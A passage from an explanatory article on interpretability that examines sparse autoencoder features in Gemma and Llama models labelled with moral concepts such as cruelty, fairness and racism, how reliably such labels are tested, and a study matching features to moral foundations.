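| Cruelty | Gemma 2 2B, 9 | 15501 | references to moral and ethical issues surrounding wartime atrocities and animal testing | torture 0.87, cruelty 0.84 | 0.379% |
| Violence | Gemma 2 9B, 31 | 9873 | expressions and discussions surrounding violence and abuse | oblivion 0.57, relentlessly 0.55 | 0.198% |
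| Violence | Llama 3.1 8B, 28 | 30148 | instances of violence or abuse, particularly physical punishment | beat 0.45, torture 0.35 | 0.180% |
| Animal cruelty | Gemma 2 9B chat, 31, wide | 20871 | content related to animal research ethics and regulations | animal 1.82, cruelty 1.46 | 0.097% |
| Animal cruelty | Llama 3.1 8B, 25 | 10262 | references to animal rights and objections to hunting practices | animal 0.44, cruelty 0.36 | 0.092% |
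| Animal cruelty | Llama 3.1 8B, 29 | 5821 | references to animal welfare and ethical treatment of animals | animal 0.37, cruelty 0.35 | 0.097% |
| Fairness | Gemma 2 2B, 17 | 8831 | concepts related to fairness and equitable treatment | Fair 1.29, ytale 0.85 | 0.174% |
| Fairness | Gemma 2 9B chat, 20 | 13535 | references to fairness and justice | unfair 0.96, injustice 0.80 | 0.260% |
| Fairness | Llama 3.1 8B, 18 | 27967 | issues related to fairness and injustice in societal systems | fairness 0.48, unfair 0.40 | 0.297% |
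| Discrimination | Gemma 2 9B, 22 | 6749 | references to racism and bigotry | racist 0.86, homophobic 0.78 | 0.539% |
| Discrimination | Gemma 2 9B, 24 | 456 | terms related to racism and social inequality, particularly focusing on minority experiences | racial 0.98, racism 0.98 | 0.973% |
| Discrimination | Gemma 3 27B chat, 16, wide | 6488 | racial discrimination and justice | racial 0.71, racist 0.58 | – |
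| Discrimination | Llama 3.1 8B, 26 | 9965 | references to racism and racial bias in societal contexts | race 0.70, racism 0.54 | 0.662% |
| Theft | Gemma 2 2B, 8 | 10336 | references to various forms of theft and robbery (shortened) | theft 0.68, robbers 0.66 | 0.183% |
| Theft | Gemma 2 2B, 12 | 5209 | references to stealing or theft | theft 1.48, steal 1.43 | 0.204% |
| Theft | Llama 3.1 8B, 24 | 14046 | references to crime and criminal plots | rob 0.37, robbery 0.35 | 0.122% |
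| Theft | Llama 3.1 8B, 26 | 1474 | references to theft and stolen items | steal 0.61, theft 0.60 | 0.364% |
| Exploitation | Gemma 2 9B, 0 | 9024 | terms related to exploitation | exploited 1.32, exploitation 1.28 | 0.201% |
| Guilt | Gemma 2 9B chat, 9, wide | 4315 | expressions of guilt and shame | guilt 0.61, conscience 0.36 | 0.026% |
| Remorse | Gemma 2 2B, 13 | 14286 | instances of regret and expressions of remorse | voluntarily 0.81, remorse 0.77 | 0.292% |
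| Guilt | Llama 3.1 8B, 22, wide | 5715 | reflections on personal accountability and guilt | guilty 0.20, guilt 0.11 | 0.046% |

For most rows, the page is reasonable evidence that the dictionary has a feature tied to this vocabulary, but not that the model uses the feature to make moral judgments. A base model needs to represent torture to continue a war report, whether or not it tends to condemn torture. Causal evidence would require changing the feature while the model answers a moral question.

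A concept with no row, such as betrayal, may still have a feature, for the same reasons that a failed label search is weak evidence that a feature doesn't exist. The rows aren't a random sample, so counting them can't show how common moral features are.

Llama's scores are mostly lower than Gemma's. The scores grow with the length of the decoder direction and the size of the numbers in the output matrix, and both can differ between suites, so the lower scores don't mean that Llama's moral features are weaker.

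### Moral vocabulary and harmful subject matter

Features 4119 and 264 promote words for discussing morality, while the features for theft, violence and cruelty mostly promote words for particular harms. The morality features may well be inactive on "The guard beat the prisoner until he passed out", which describes harm without moral vocabulary. The harm features may likewise be inactive on "Kant based his ethics on duty", which mentions no harm. The features for particular harms are the better starting point for detecting harmful text, but studying moral reasoning may require both kinds.

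Feature 15501 is the closest thing in the catalogue to a general cruelty feature. Its label mentions wartime atrocities and animal testing, but the words it promotes are broader. They include "torture", "cruelty", "abuse", "atrocities", the Chinese character 虐 (cruel treatment) and "tortura", which means torture in several Romance languages. Since these words come from several languages, the feature is unlikely to be about English spelling. It was also active on nearly 18,000 tokens of the sample, which seems like a lot for two such narrow subjects. GPT-4o mini may have written the label from a handful of passages that happened to concern those subjects.

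The violence feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes a stranger list of words: "oblivion", "relentlessly", "death", "merciless" and "alive". These make sense as continuations, as in "beaten to death", "buried alive" or "bombed into oblivion". Neuronpedia also shows a second label, from Claude Haiku 4.5, for emotional or violent language about harm and suffering, which would cover a novel about grief as well as a report of an assault. The promoted words fit physical violence better, but they don't rule out the broader label, because they are likely continuations of the text that activates the feature, not the text itself.

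Llama's violence feature is more specific. It promotes "beat", "beating" and "beaten", followed by forms of "torture". It also promotes the token "tort", which could be the start of "torture" or the legal term for a civil wrong.

The three animal features cover the contested subject of how people treat animals, rather than cruelty itself. All three promote "animal" more than "cruelty". Feature 5821 in Llama also promotes "slaughter" and "factory", presumably from factory farming, and feature 10262 also promotes "humane". Neuronpedia has two labels for the Gemma version, one about the ethics and regulation of animal research and the other about "animal research and cruelty". An article praising a well-run animal shelter might activate any of these features.

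GPT-4o mini's label for Llama feature 14046 is too broad. It mentions crime and criminal plots, but the words the feature promotes concern robbery, including "getaway" and the beginnings of "burglary". Unusually, the suppressed words also make sense, since six of the ten are forms of "abuse". Someone using this feature to detect crime in general could miss domestic violence altogether.

### Fairness and social bias

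Both suites have a feature that promotes words about fairness in the moral sense. Feature 13535 in the Gemma 2 9B chat model promotes "unfair", "fairer" and "injustice", and feature 27967 in Llama promotes "fairness", "justice" and "injustice". These features probably concern the topic of fairness, since the lists contain words for both just and unjust treatment, and a feature that detected unfair acts should promote mainly the negative words.

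Feature 8831 in Gemma 2 2B has a similar label, but its promoted words are mostly spellings of "fair", along with "fairs" and "ytale", the rest of "fairytale". Despite its label, this looks like a feature for the word in all its senses, and it might be just as active on a report from a county fair.

The discrimination features concern race and prejudice as topics. The top words of feature 9965 in Llama include "race", "races" and "racial", which appear in census reports as well as in accounts of injustice. Feature 456 in Gemma 2 9B was active on almost 1% of the tokens in the sample (about 30,600), so it probably responds to a lot of neutral text about race. Feature 6749 is closer to a moral concept because the words it promotes, "racist", "homophobic", "Prejudice", "bigotry" and "hate", express disapproval and cover more than race.

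Fairness and discrimination overlap, but a test of one is a poor test of the other. For example, a landlord who keeps every tenant's deposit is unfair to all of them equally, so the race features would have no reason to be active. A racism feature doesn't show that the model is biased, because the model needs some representation of racism to recognise a racist remark. A feature page also doesn't show how the model treats people of different races.

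Several of these pages may also describe the same concept at different layers. In Gemma 2 9B, feature 456 at layer 24 and a feature at layer 25 promote almost the same words, led by "racism", "racist" and "racial". The residual stream carries information forward, so each layer's dictionary can learn its own copy of a concept. Counting the two features separately would exaggerate the number of moral concepts. The smaller Gemma 2 2B has a similar feature at layer 13, with "racial" at 1.18 and "discrimination" at 0.80, which suggests the concept doesn't require a large model.

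### Wrongdoing and guilt

A general feature for wrongdoing would be the most interesting find, but the available candidates are weak. Feature 5644 has the right label, but the words it promotes are nearly all forms of "wrong". The others are the Portuguese "errado" and "sbag", the start of the Italian word for "mistaken", and both concern error more than evil. The feature may therefore be active on non-moral phrases such as "wrong number" and "wrong answer". The exploitation feature is similarly ambiguous, because "exploit" is also a computer security term for a way to attack a program.

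The guilt features match their concept better. Feature 4315 promotes "guilt", "conscience" and "feel", plus two Chinese characters for guilt and shame, so it seems to concern the emotion rather than a court's verdict. Llama's feature 5715 is less clear because its top word is "guilty" and it also promotes "culprit". Feature 14286 promotes "remorse", "penance" and "apologized", words for responses to a wrong. These features might not activate on text about a wrong if the person who did it feels no guilt.

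Llama has two features with labels about wrongdoing in general, but their word lists don't support the labels. Feature 13265 at layer 20 is labeled "phrases indicating a sense of wrongdoing or moral issues". It promotes fragments such as "achen" and "ollen", and its density is 0.004%, or about 126 tokens in the sample. Feature 129483, in the wide layer 17 dictionary, has a label about evidence of misconduct and promotes "signs", "involvement" and "being". It could be preparing the model for "signs of involvement in a crime", but the scores are below 0.1, no larger than those of the unrelated words it suppresses.

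### When the label is moral and the words are not

Other features also have labels that don't match the words they promote. In a wide dictionary at layer 17 of Llama, the words promoted by ethics feature 127109 include "idle", "Greens" and "speech". A dictionary that Joseph Bloom trained for the first Gemma 2B chat model, before Gemma Scope, has an ethics feature that promotes "ones" and "it". The same dictionary has a feature labeled as relating to the mistreatment of animals that promotes fragments of computer code.

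Either the label is wrong, or it correctly describes the text that activates the feature and the effect on the output is indirect. It is often impossible to tell which from the page alone. For feature 11388 at layer 20 of Llama, the label and the promoted words could be consistent. The label concerns moral and ethical dilemmas, and the feature promotes "personally", "I", "balance" and "Should", which could plausibly open someone's opinion on a dilemma. If so, the feature is more useful for studying how a model starts a moral answer than one that only promotes the word "ethics". But the scores are low, at 0.20 for "personally" and −0.15 for the most suppressed word, and the feature also promotes "Cave".

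### Early and late layers

Three Llama features with labels about animal welfare show how depth affects the words a feature promotes. Feature 279 at layer 5 promotes "unei", "hlas" and ".createObject", while the features at layers 25 and 29 promote "animal" and "cruelty". The layer 5 feature has 26 layers after it and the layer 29 feature has only two, so the word list leaves out far more of the early feature's effect. Features about violence and discrimination follow the same pattern. Two features at layer 8, one for the condemnation of sexual assault and one for discrimination and social justice, promote meaningless fragments, and so does a feature for moral judgements at layer 10. Related features at layers 26 and 28 promote "racism" and "torture". Lee and colleagues report the same difficulty with early layers more generally.

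Gemma's early features look much better than Llama's. The exploitation feature at layer 0 and the "wrong" feature at layer 1 already promote recognisable words, and the ethics feature at layer 2 promotes "moral" along with code fragments. This is probably because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the start and to score them at the end, whereas Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices. In the first layers, the residual stream still consists largely of the current token's vector. A Gemma feature for "wrong" will therefore point roughly along the vector for that word, and multiplying by the same matrix gives back "wrong". The clean lists of promoted words in Gemma's first layers probably reflect the word the model has just read and have little bearing on what it will write.

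Deeper Gemma features, such as the cruelty feature at layer 9, promote more than the forms of one word. The theft features at layers 8 and 12 of the 2B model both promote "theft" and "stolen". The score for "theft" is 0.68 at layer 8 and 1.48 at layer 12, and only the layer 8 list contains a code fragment. But the rest of the layer 8 list is mostly about robbery, with words such as "robbers" and "robbed", while the layer 12 list has forms of "steal". The two features may therefore represent different concepts, so the higher score at layer 12 may not be an effect of depth.

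Even in late layers, a feature's list of promoted tokens can be hard to read. Feature 5056, at layer 29 of Llama, has a label about moral and ethical judgements, but it promotes "ed", "ing" and "ingly". It comes from a dictionary for the MLP output rather than the residual stream, and it may help the model finish words that the tokenizer splits into pieces.

Lee and colleagues' own method also includes the responses of other layers, and uses the encoder as well as the decoder. They report that it finds coherent words for features whose standard lists are unreadable. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, two small Gemma 3 models and Qwen 3 1.7B, so it is unknown whether it would work on Llama's early moral features.

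## Tests of whether feature labels are accurate

GPT-4o mini wrote almost every label in the catalogue after reading a few passages, so each label is a guess about how the feature behaves on other text. Researchers test the labels with a second language model, the judge. The judge reads the label and some new passages, without seeing the activations, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The score is the share of its predictions that are right. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, call this test detection. They also use fuzzing, in which they mark some tokens in each passage and the judge decides whether those tokens activate the feature. A label that names the right words but the wrong context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

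The score depends on the mix of passages. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for dictionaries, uses 14 passages per feature, ten chosen at random and four from text that activates the feature. Most features rarely activate, so a judge that ignored the label and always answered "inactive" would be right on about ten of the 14, or 71%. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test five times on a Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,000 features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The average score was 0.839, or nearly 12 passages out of 14, and it hardly varied between runs. That consistency doesn't show that the test measures label accuracy. Chanin checked several other tests against artificial data with known features, but couldn't do this for the label test because the artificial data contain no language.

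### Two kinds of error

A single score also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of error. Suppose a dictionary has a feature labeled "cruelty", and someone reads 10,000 passages, recording whether each is about cruelty and whether the feature is active on it. The feature may be active on passages that aren't about cruelty, or inactive on passages that are.

| | Feature active | Feature silent | Total |
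|---|---|---|---|
| About cruelty | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Not about cruelty | 20 | 9,780 | 9,800 |

Of the 100 passages on which the feature is active, 80 are about cruelty and 20 are about something else, perhaps a "cruel winter". This error is fairly mild. The feature is also inactive on 120 of the 200 passages about cruelty, which is a much worse error because anyone using it to find such passages would miss 60% of them.

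The usual test score barely drops when a feature fails to activate on passages that fit its label. Suppose the test has 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and the judge recognises cruelty perfectly. Of the 50 passages that activate the feature, 40 are about cruelty, so the judge gets 40 right. Only 1.2% of the passages that don't activate it are about cruelty, so the judge gets more than 49 of those 50 right on average. The score is 0.89. A feature that was active on all 200 cruelty passages, with the same share of irrelevant activations, would score 0.90.

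*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) breaks down the label scores for features of Llama 3.2 1B. When the judge predicted from the label that a feature was active, it was right 85% of the time, but it found only 64% of the active passages, so the features were often active on text that their labels didn't cover. The paper attributes this to the labels mainly describing the passages that activate a feature most strongly, while the test includes weaker ones. As in the cruelty example, the 85% is little evidence that the features are reliably active on text that fits their labels.

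Paulo and colleagues found that when the labelling model was shown only the passages that activated a feature most strongly, its labels were specific but missed much of what activated the feature. Labels based on passages from every level of activation strength were sometimes too broad to be useful. Neuronpedia bases its labels on strongly activating passages, so they are more likely to be too narrow, as the label of Gemma's general cruelty feature probably is.

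A feature with a poor score may still be meaningful. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. No simple description covers the text that activates it, and its detection score is only 0.6. They also showed the labelling model passages of 32 tokens, which they expect to work badly for features that depend on longer passages, as some moral features probably do.

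### Features that stay silent

Measuring how often a feature fails to activate when it should requires new text that ought to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use a language model to write this text. For each feature, they collect 15 passages that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and cut each one down to the activating token and ten tokens on either side. They give these to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini isn't given a label, so a bad label can't cause a low result. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) also recommends testing features without labels, because choices made in writing the labels affect the scores.

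Tian and colleagues' main test covered 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, taken from the million-feature layer 12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad passages, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with the feature's real examples, without knowing which passages had failed. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the feature. The passages were therefore mostly good. However, for three of the eight features with a sensitivity of zero, the scores may be too low because the new passages may have begun too abruptly with the text that should have activated the feature.

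The 6% figure probably understates the problem for moral features. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the passages were shortened, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. A feature that distinguishes fraud from an ordinary sale only when several sentences of context are present would therefore not have been tested.

Average sensitivity is lower in wider dictionaries. It was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Matryoshka dictionaries showed the same decline, so Gemma Scope 2 may have this problem too. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature does not activate because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a cruelty feature might be inactive on a torture scene because the dictionary also has a torture feature. A narrower dictionary is therefore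 a safer place to look for a broad moral concept.

A perfect sensitivity score wouldn't prove that a moral label is right, because the new passages are modeled on the feature's existing examples. If all the examples for a cruelty feature come from war reports, the new passages will be war reports too. The feature could then score 1.0 and still not activate on a story about a child tormenting a cat.

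### Partly random dictionaries

A feature could pass all of these tests without matching anything the model itself represents. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this by training partly random dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. There were three versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
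- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, so chance largely determines which text activates each feature.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the decoder directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

Korznikov and colleagues then sampled 200 features from each dictionary for Gemma's layer 12. GPT-4o mini labelled each feature from the passages that activated it most strongly, and a separate copy tested each label on 50 passages where the feature was active and 50 where it was not. For one common type of dictionary, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained version 0.90. GPT-4o mini labelled one feature in a partly random dictionary "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would have looked like a good moral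 feature on Neuronpedia.

The partly random dictionaries also scored close to fully trained ones on other tests. In the main comparison, they scored 0.69 at identifying a concept from a single feature, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, for example by swapping features so that the model places Paris in Japan.

A separate experiment suggests that features for rare moral concepts are less trustworthy than features for common ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, and trained four types of dictionary on it. Three of the four, including the JumpReLU type that Google uses, recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Yet these dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally seem a respectable result.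 The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, but on real models it had no such advantage over its partly random versions. If dictionaries for real models behave similarly, a feature labeled "blackmail" is less likely to match something in the model than one labeled "violence".

### Hidden polysemanticity

Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that average scores hide bad labels on the features that matter most. They rank features by dominance, which is a feature's average share of its dictionary's total activation. Their judge reads a feature's label and three passages, on which the feature has low, medium and high activation, and ranks the passages by activation. Guessing would succeed one time in six. Across more than 600 dictionaries, the judge got the order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest.

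This gap is small and varies by dictionary type. It was about five percentage points for TopK, which He and colleagues used to train Llama Scope, although Zhang and Wang tested no Llama models. For JumpReLU, dominant features did slightly better than the others, but not significantly. Zhang and Wang suggest that their JumpReLU dictionaries may have had too many active features for the effect to appear. Feature pages don't report dominance, so it is hard to say how far the finding applies to the moral features in the catalogue.

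The ordering test also shows that a feature's label is little help in predicting how strongly a passage will activate it. Even for the less dominant features, the judge got the order wrong more than a third of the time. The passages that activate a cruelty feature most strongly may therefore not describe the worst cruelty.

Zhang and Wang also explain how a feature with two meanings can get a perfect score. In their example, a feature is active on both Socrates and Los Angeles, but its label mentions only Socrates. Random test passages will probably mention neither, in which case the judge will be right every time by predicting that the feature is inactive. SAEBench avoids this by including active passages, but it includes only four, so a rarer second meaning could still go unnoticed.

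Dominant features were also more likely to have near-duplicates, meaning features with almost the same decoder direction. Some near-duplicates are active in different contexts. For instance, a dictionary might have one cruelty feature for war and another for animals, each inactive on the other's subject. The label "cruelty" would be too broad for either feature, although together they would cover more of the concept than either does alone.

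### No breakdown for moral concepts

None of these papers reports separate scores for moral or abstract features. Tian and colleagues mention a feature for harmful requests, but only as an illustration. The closest result is from the work on Llama 3.2 1B, where more specific features tended to have better scores. This is only weak evidence that a broad moral concept such as injustice would score badly, because that work is about features for particular languages.

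### What the random baselines leave standing

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can reply that the random dictionaries were only partly random. The encoder, which controls when a feature is active, was still trained in both the frozen-decoder and soft-frozen versions. The label "words expressing kindness" describes the text that activates the feature, so it could be accurate even if the decoder direction were random. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Training the encoder evidently makes a large difference to label scores.

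The soft-frozen limit is also fairly loose. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen feature almost certainly cannot match a given concept's direction exactly, but it can learn to point partly in that direction, which may be enough for a good score.

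Fully trained dictionaries still explained significantly more variance than the random versions in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 and at editing facts in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". But the baselines undermine the common inference that a high label score means the model represents the labelled concept along that feature's direction.

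Another possible defence is that a concept is represented by a group of features rather than a single feature. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by using five features to identify each concept, and the fully trained dictionaries outperformed the best random ones by only 3–8%. They add that researchers usually label and steer single features, so relying on groups would sacrifice much of what people want from a dictionary.

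Some uses of a feature don't depend on its label, because removing the feature has the same effect on a model's answers whatever the label is. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) selected features whose promoted words form a coherent group (about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 dictionaries) and removed them one at a time from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In 88–100% of cases, depending on the layer, this changed the logit of the top word more than removing a comparable feature without a coherent group did. An ethics feature like 4119, which promotes only forms of "moral" and "ethics", would probably behave the same way. But Liu and Deng measured the effect on a single word, in the passage where each feature was most active, which doesn't show that a feature affects moral judgements.

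Dictionaries can also help researchers find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. Zhang and Wang attribute this defence to Peng and colleagues, who accept that supervised methods may do better when the concept is known in advance. A wrong label does limited damage in this kind of search if the researcher treats it as a hypothesis and tests it on other data.

### How far to trust a bare moral label

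A label such as "cruelty" is a good reason to open a feature's page and read the passages, since those that activate the feature most strongly will probably fit the label. The label alone is much weaker evidence that the feature covers cruelty in general, and two labelling models may not even agree on the concept, as with feature 71496. A high detection score supports the label for the strongest passages but does little to rule out that the feature fails to activate on other passages about cruelty.

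A label is more trustworthy if it has been tested on passages that someone chose without looking at the feature. For cruelty, the test could use 100 passages that depict it in war, in families, in schools and towards animals, some without any moral vocabulary, and another 100 that use words like "cruel" and "brutal" about weather or exams. If the feature is active on 80 of the first set and five of the second, the label "cruelty" is reasonable. If it is active on 30 of the first set, all about war, the label should be narrowed to cruelty in war. The labels in the catalogue come with no such test, so for now they are best used to find candidate features that still need checking.

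## Matching open features to moral scenarios and value surveys

Researchers can start with moral scenarios and look for the features that match them, rather than start with a feature and test its label. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) used 1,325 one-sentence scenarios to find matching features in dictionaries for four models, including the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They then steered the models with those features to see whether this changed the models' answers to a moral questionnaire.

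### The five moral foundations

Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgement has one basis or several. The theory of dyadic morality traces it to the perception that someone is harming someone else. Yu and colleagues use a rival theory, moral foundations theory, which divides morality into five concerns. The table lists each concern with an invented example of a breach.

| Foundation | What people value | Example of a breach |
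|---|---|---|
| Care | kindness and protection from suffering | jeering at a stranger who has fallen over |
| Fairness | justice, rights and honest dealing | hiding profits from a business partner |
| Loyalty | allegiance to one's group and sacrifice for it | selling the team's plans to a rival |
| Authority | respect for legitimate leaders and traditions | shouting down a judge in court |
| Sanctity | purity and restraint of bodily impulses | eating a pet that died in an accident |

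A search based on this theory can only find features for these five concerns. But it includes three concerns (loyalty, authority and sanctity) for which the catalogue of feature pages has nothing.

### From scenarios to concept vectors

The scenarios build on the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short descriptions of wrongs that psychologists use in surveys. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write more in the same style, until each moral foundation had between 216 and 242 scenarios. In one new scenario, a woman mutters that a passenger's clothes look ridiculous. Experts reviewed all the new scenarios, and 39 people rated samples of the old and new ones for wrongness on a scale from 1 to 5. The old scenarios averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, a difference within the margin the researchers had set as negligible.

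Another 216 scenarios serve as controls. They describe breaches of social convention, such as wearing pyjamas to the office, which is odd but which few people would call immoral. Comparing the moral scenarios with these controls should remove whatever the model represents about strange behaviour in general.

For each scenario, the researchers recorded the residual stream on the last token. They averaged these vectors over the scenarios for a foundation, then subtracted the average over the controls:

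$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B} h_j.$$

Here $A$ is the set of scenarios for one foundation, $B$ is the set of convention breaches, and $h_i$ is the activity on scenario $i$. The result is a concept vector, which the researchers scaled to length 1. Each foundation has one concept vector per layer.

A concept vector contains every consistent difference between the two sets, whether or not the difference is moral. Yu and colleagues checked for differences in length and sentiment. The scenarios for the foundations average 13 to 15 words, against 12 for the controls, and a word-based measure of sentiment showed no general negative shift. Neither check covers seriousness. The moral scenarios presumably describe worse behaviour than the controls, so part of each vector may represent how bad an act is rather than which foundation it violates.

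The vectors were fairly weak when tested on real text. The researchers took Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, measured how far the model's activity on each post pointed along the matching vector, and reported the layer with the best separation. Across the seven base models in this test, authority separated best. In the median model, a random authority post scored higher than a random non-moral post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Loyalty separated worst, at 56%. In the Llama chat model, the fairness vector sometimes pointed the wrong way, with non-moral posts scoring higher than posts about fairness. The vectors capture some of what people mean by these concerns, but they are a noisy target for matching features.

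### Finding the features closest to a vector

The next step compares each concept vector with the decoder direction $d_i$ of every feature in the dictionary for that layer, using cosine similarity:

$$r_i = \frac{d_i \cdot v}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The earlier dictionary with features for theft, money and fraud can illustrate this. Suppose the average activity is (2.0, 2.5) on scenarios about swindles and (0.8, 1.6) on breaches of convention. The difference is (1.2, 0.9), and dividing it by its length, 1.5, gives the concept vector (0.8, 0.6). The fraud feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8), so its similarity to the concept vector is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. Theft, at (1, 0), gets 0.8. Money, at (0, 1), gets 0.6 even though money is not wrong in itself, because swindles involve money more often than breaches of convention do.

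Yu and colleagues kept the ten features with the highest similarity for each foundation, at every fourth layer from 3 to 27. For the base model they used Llama Scope. For the chat model they used a dictionary trained on web text and conversations, from the public software library SAELens. Both have about 131,000 features per layer.

With so many features, some will be unusually close to any given direction by chance. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative, but the ten closest of 131,000 random directions would average about 0.06. The researchers report that their matches are well above a random baseline at every layer. They describe this baseline as the expected similarity to an arbitrary direction, so it is unclear whether it also uses the ten best matches. If it averages over all features, picking the ten best would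 by itself explain some of the gap.

Similarity peaked near the middle of the network for all five foundations, at layer 15 in the chat model and layer 19 in the base model. Because the search tested only every fourth layer, the true peaks could be a few layers away. Someone looking for moral features in Llama 3.1 8B could reasonably start with the dictionaries for these layers.

### What the matched features respond to

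Yu and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, through the models to find out what text activates each feature, since similarity to a vector doesn't show this. For each feature, they took the 40 documents with the strongest activation and extracted the text within 64 tokens of the peak. GPT-5.1 then wrote a label. They told it to describe the pattern neutrally first, and to name a moral foundation only if the evidence strongly supported one.

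Three psychology experts and two computer science students read the passages for every feature that GPT-5.1 had assigned to a foundation. They corrected about 8% of the assignments and dropped a few labels that described content missing from the passages. This is a much better check than Neuronpedia labels usually get, but the readers saw only passages that strongly activate a feature and didn't review the features GPT-5.1 had judged non-moral.

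The search could return up to 350 features per model, or fewer if foundations share features. The published tables list 26 for the chat model and 17 for the base model. Unless the tables omit many, most of the features closest to the moral vectors had no clear moral meaning. The examples below show how much the listed features vary. L23.44965 means feature 44965 at layer 23.

| Model | Feature | Foundation | Label | Subject of the published excerpt |
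|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | L23.44965 | Care | Graphic descriptions of extreme suffering and atrocity | rabbits eaten alive by maggots |
| Chat | L19.37235 | Care | Discussing traumatic tragedies and collective suffering | gun violence in schools |
| Chat | L19.38705 | Care | Practical advice on health, safety, and care | teaching children compassion |
| Chat | L27.88535 | Care | Protect-and-care body-harm discussions | people who defended Scotland |
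| Chat | L7.35014 | Authority | Rules limited by higher moral or legal norms | the just use of authority |
| Chat | L19.90260 | Authority | Organizational management systems, methods, and processes | maintenance procedures |
| Chat | L3.96957 | Authority | Mentions of assistants and assistant roles/titles | an assistant professor |
| Chat | L7.61385 | Fairness | Evidence strength, grading, and quality of studies | screening adults for obesity |
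| Chat | L15.127154 | Sanctity | Health, immunity, and purity-from-disease discourse | how the body breaks down a drug |
| Base | L7.114048 | Care | Early childhood development and child-focused care | early language development |
| Base | L15.18957 | Sanctity | Christian children's religious and moral education | teaching children the Bible |
| Base | L3.3594 | Fairness | Moralized positivity vs negativity in life | selfish people getting their due |

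The features for suffering are the most convincing. L23.44965 is active on a passage about animals dying in pain, and a similar feature at layer 15 is active on text about the Holocaust. Both fit the harm side of the care foundation, and a reader unfamiliar with the theory would probably describe them the same way.

The authority features are much weaker candidates. The authority foundation concerns whether people ought to respect and obey those above them, but most of the 12 authority features in the chat model concern institutions, job titles or official documents as topics. One is active on polite expert advice, such as how to deal with clutter. In the base model, an authority feature is active on news of senate votes. A model needs such features just to write about the topic, as with torture in a war report. L7.35014 is a better candidate because its excerpt discusses how those in power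 should behave.

Fairness and sanctity have only two features each in the chat model. One of the fairness features is about grading medical evidence, which has no obvious connection with cheating or injustice. One of the sanctity features is about drug metabolism, which is just as far from moral purity. The five readers accepted both, so they must have applied the definitions generously.

The study also describes L19.90260 inconsistently. The text calls it a care feature for emotional distress, but the table lists it under authority, with the label about organisational management. The excerpt on maintenance procedures supports the table. Of the features listed for that layer, L19.37235, on tragedies, is the closest to distress.

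The feature numbers L23.44965 and L27.88535 appear in both the chat and the base lists, with different labels. In the base list, L23.44965 concerns the vulnerability of children. The two lists come from different dictionaries, so their numbering should be unrelated, and two chance matches among so few features would be extremely unlikely. This suggests an error in compiling at least one of the tables. Both features are worth checking against the dictionaries before use.

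GPT-5.1 assigned no feature to loyalty with high confidence in any of the four models. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the size of the text sample, not to the models. That is possible, because a feature for treason might have few strong examples in 50,000 web pages. Or the loyalty vector may have mostly picked out features for something else. When the researchers compared the foundations on the Reddit posts, loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models. In the Llama chat model, the distance between them was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. If the two vectors are nearly the same, features about institutions may have filled most of the top ten for loyalty as well.

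### Steering with the matched features

To test whether the features affect moral answers, Yu and colleagues added them to the residual stream while the model read a questionnaire. They scaled the ten decoder directions for a foundation to the same length, added them together and scaled the sum to a length of 1. If $u$ is the result, the intervention at one layer is

$$h' = h + \rho\,\bar{r}\,u,$$

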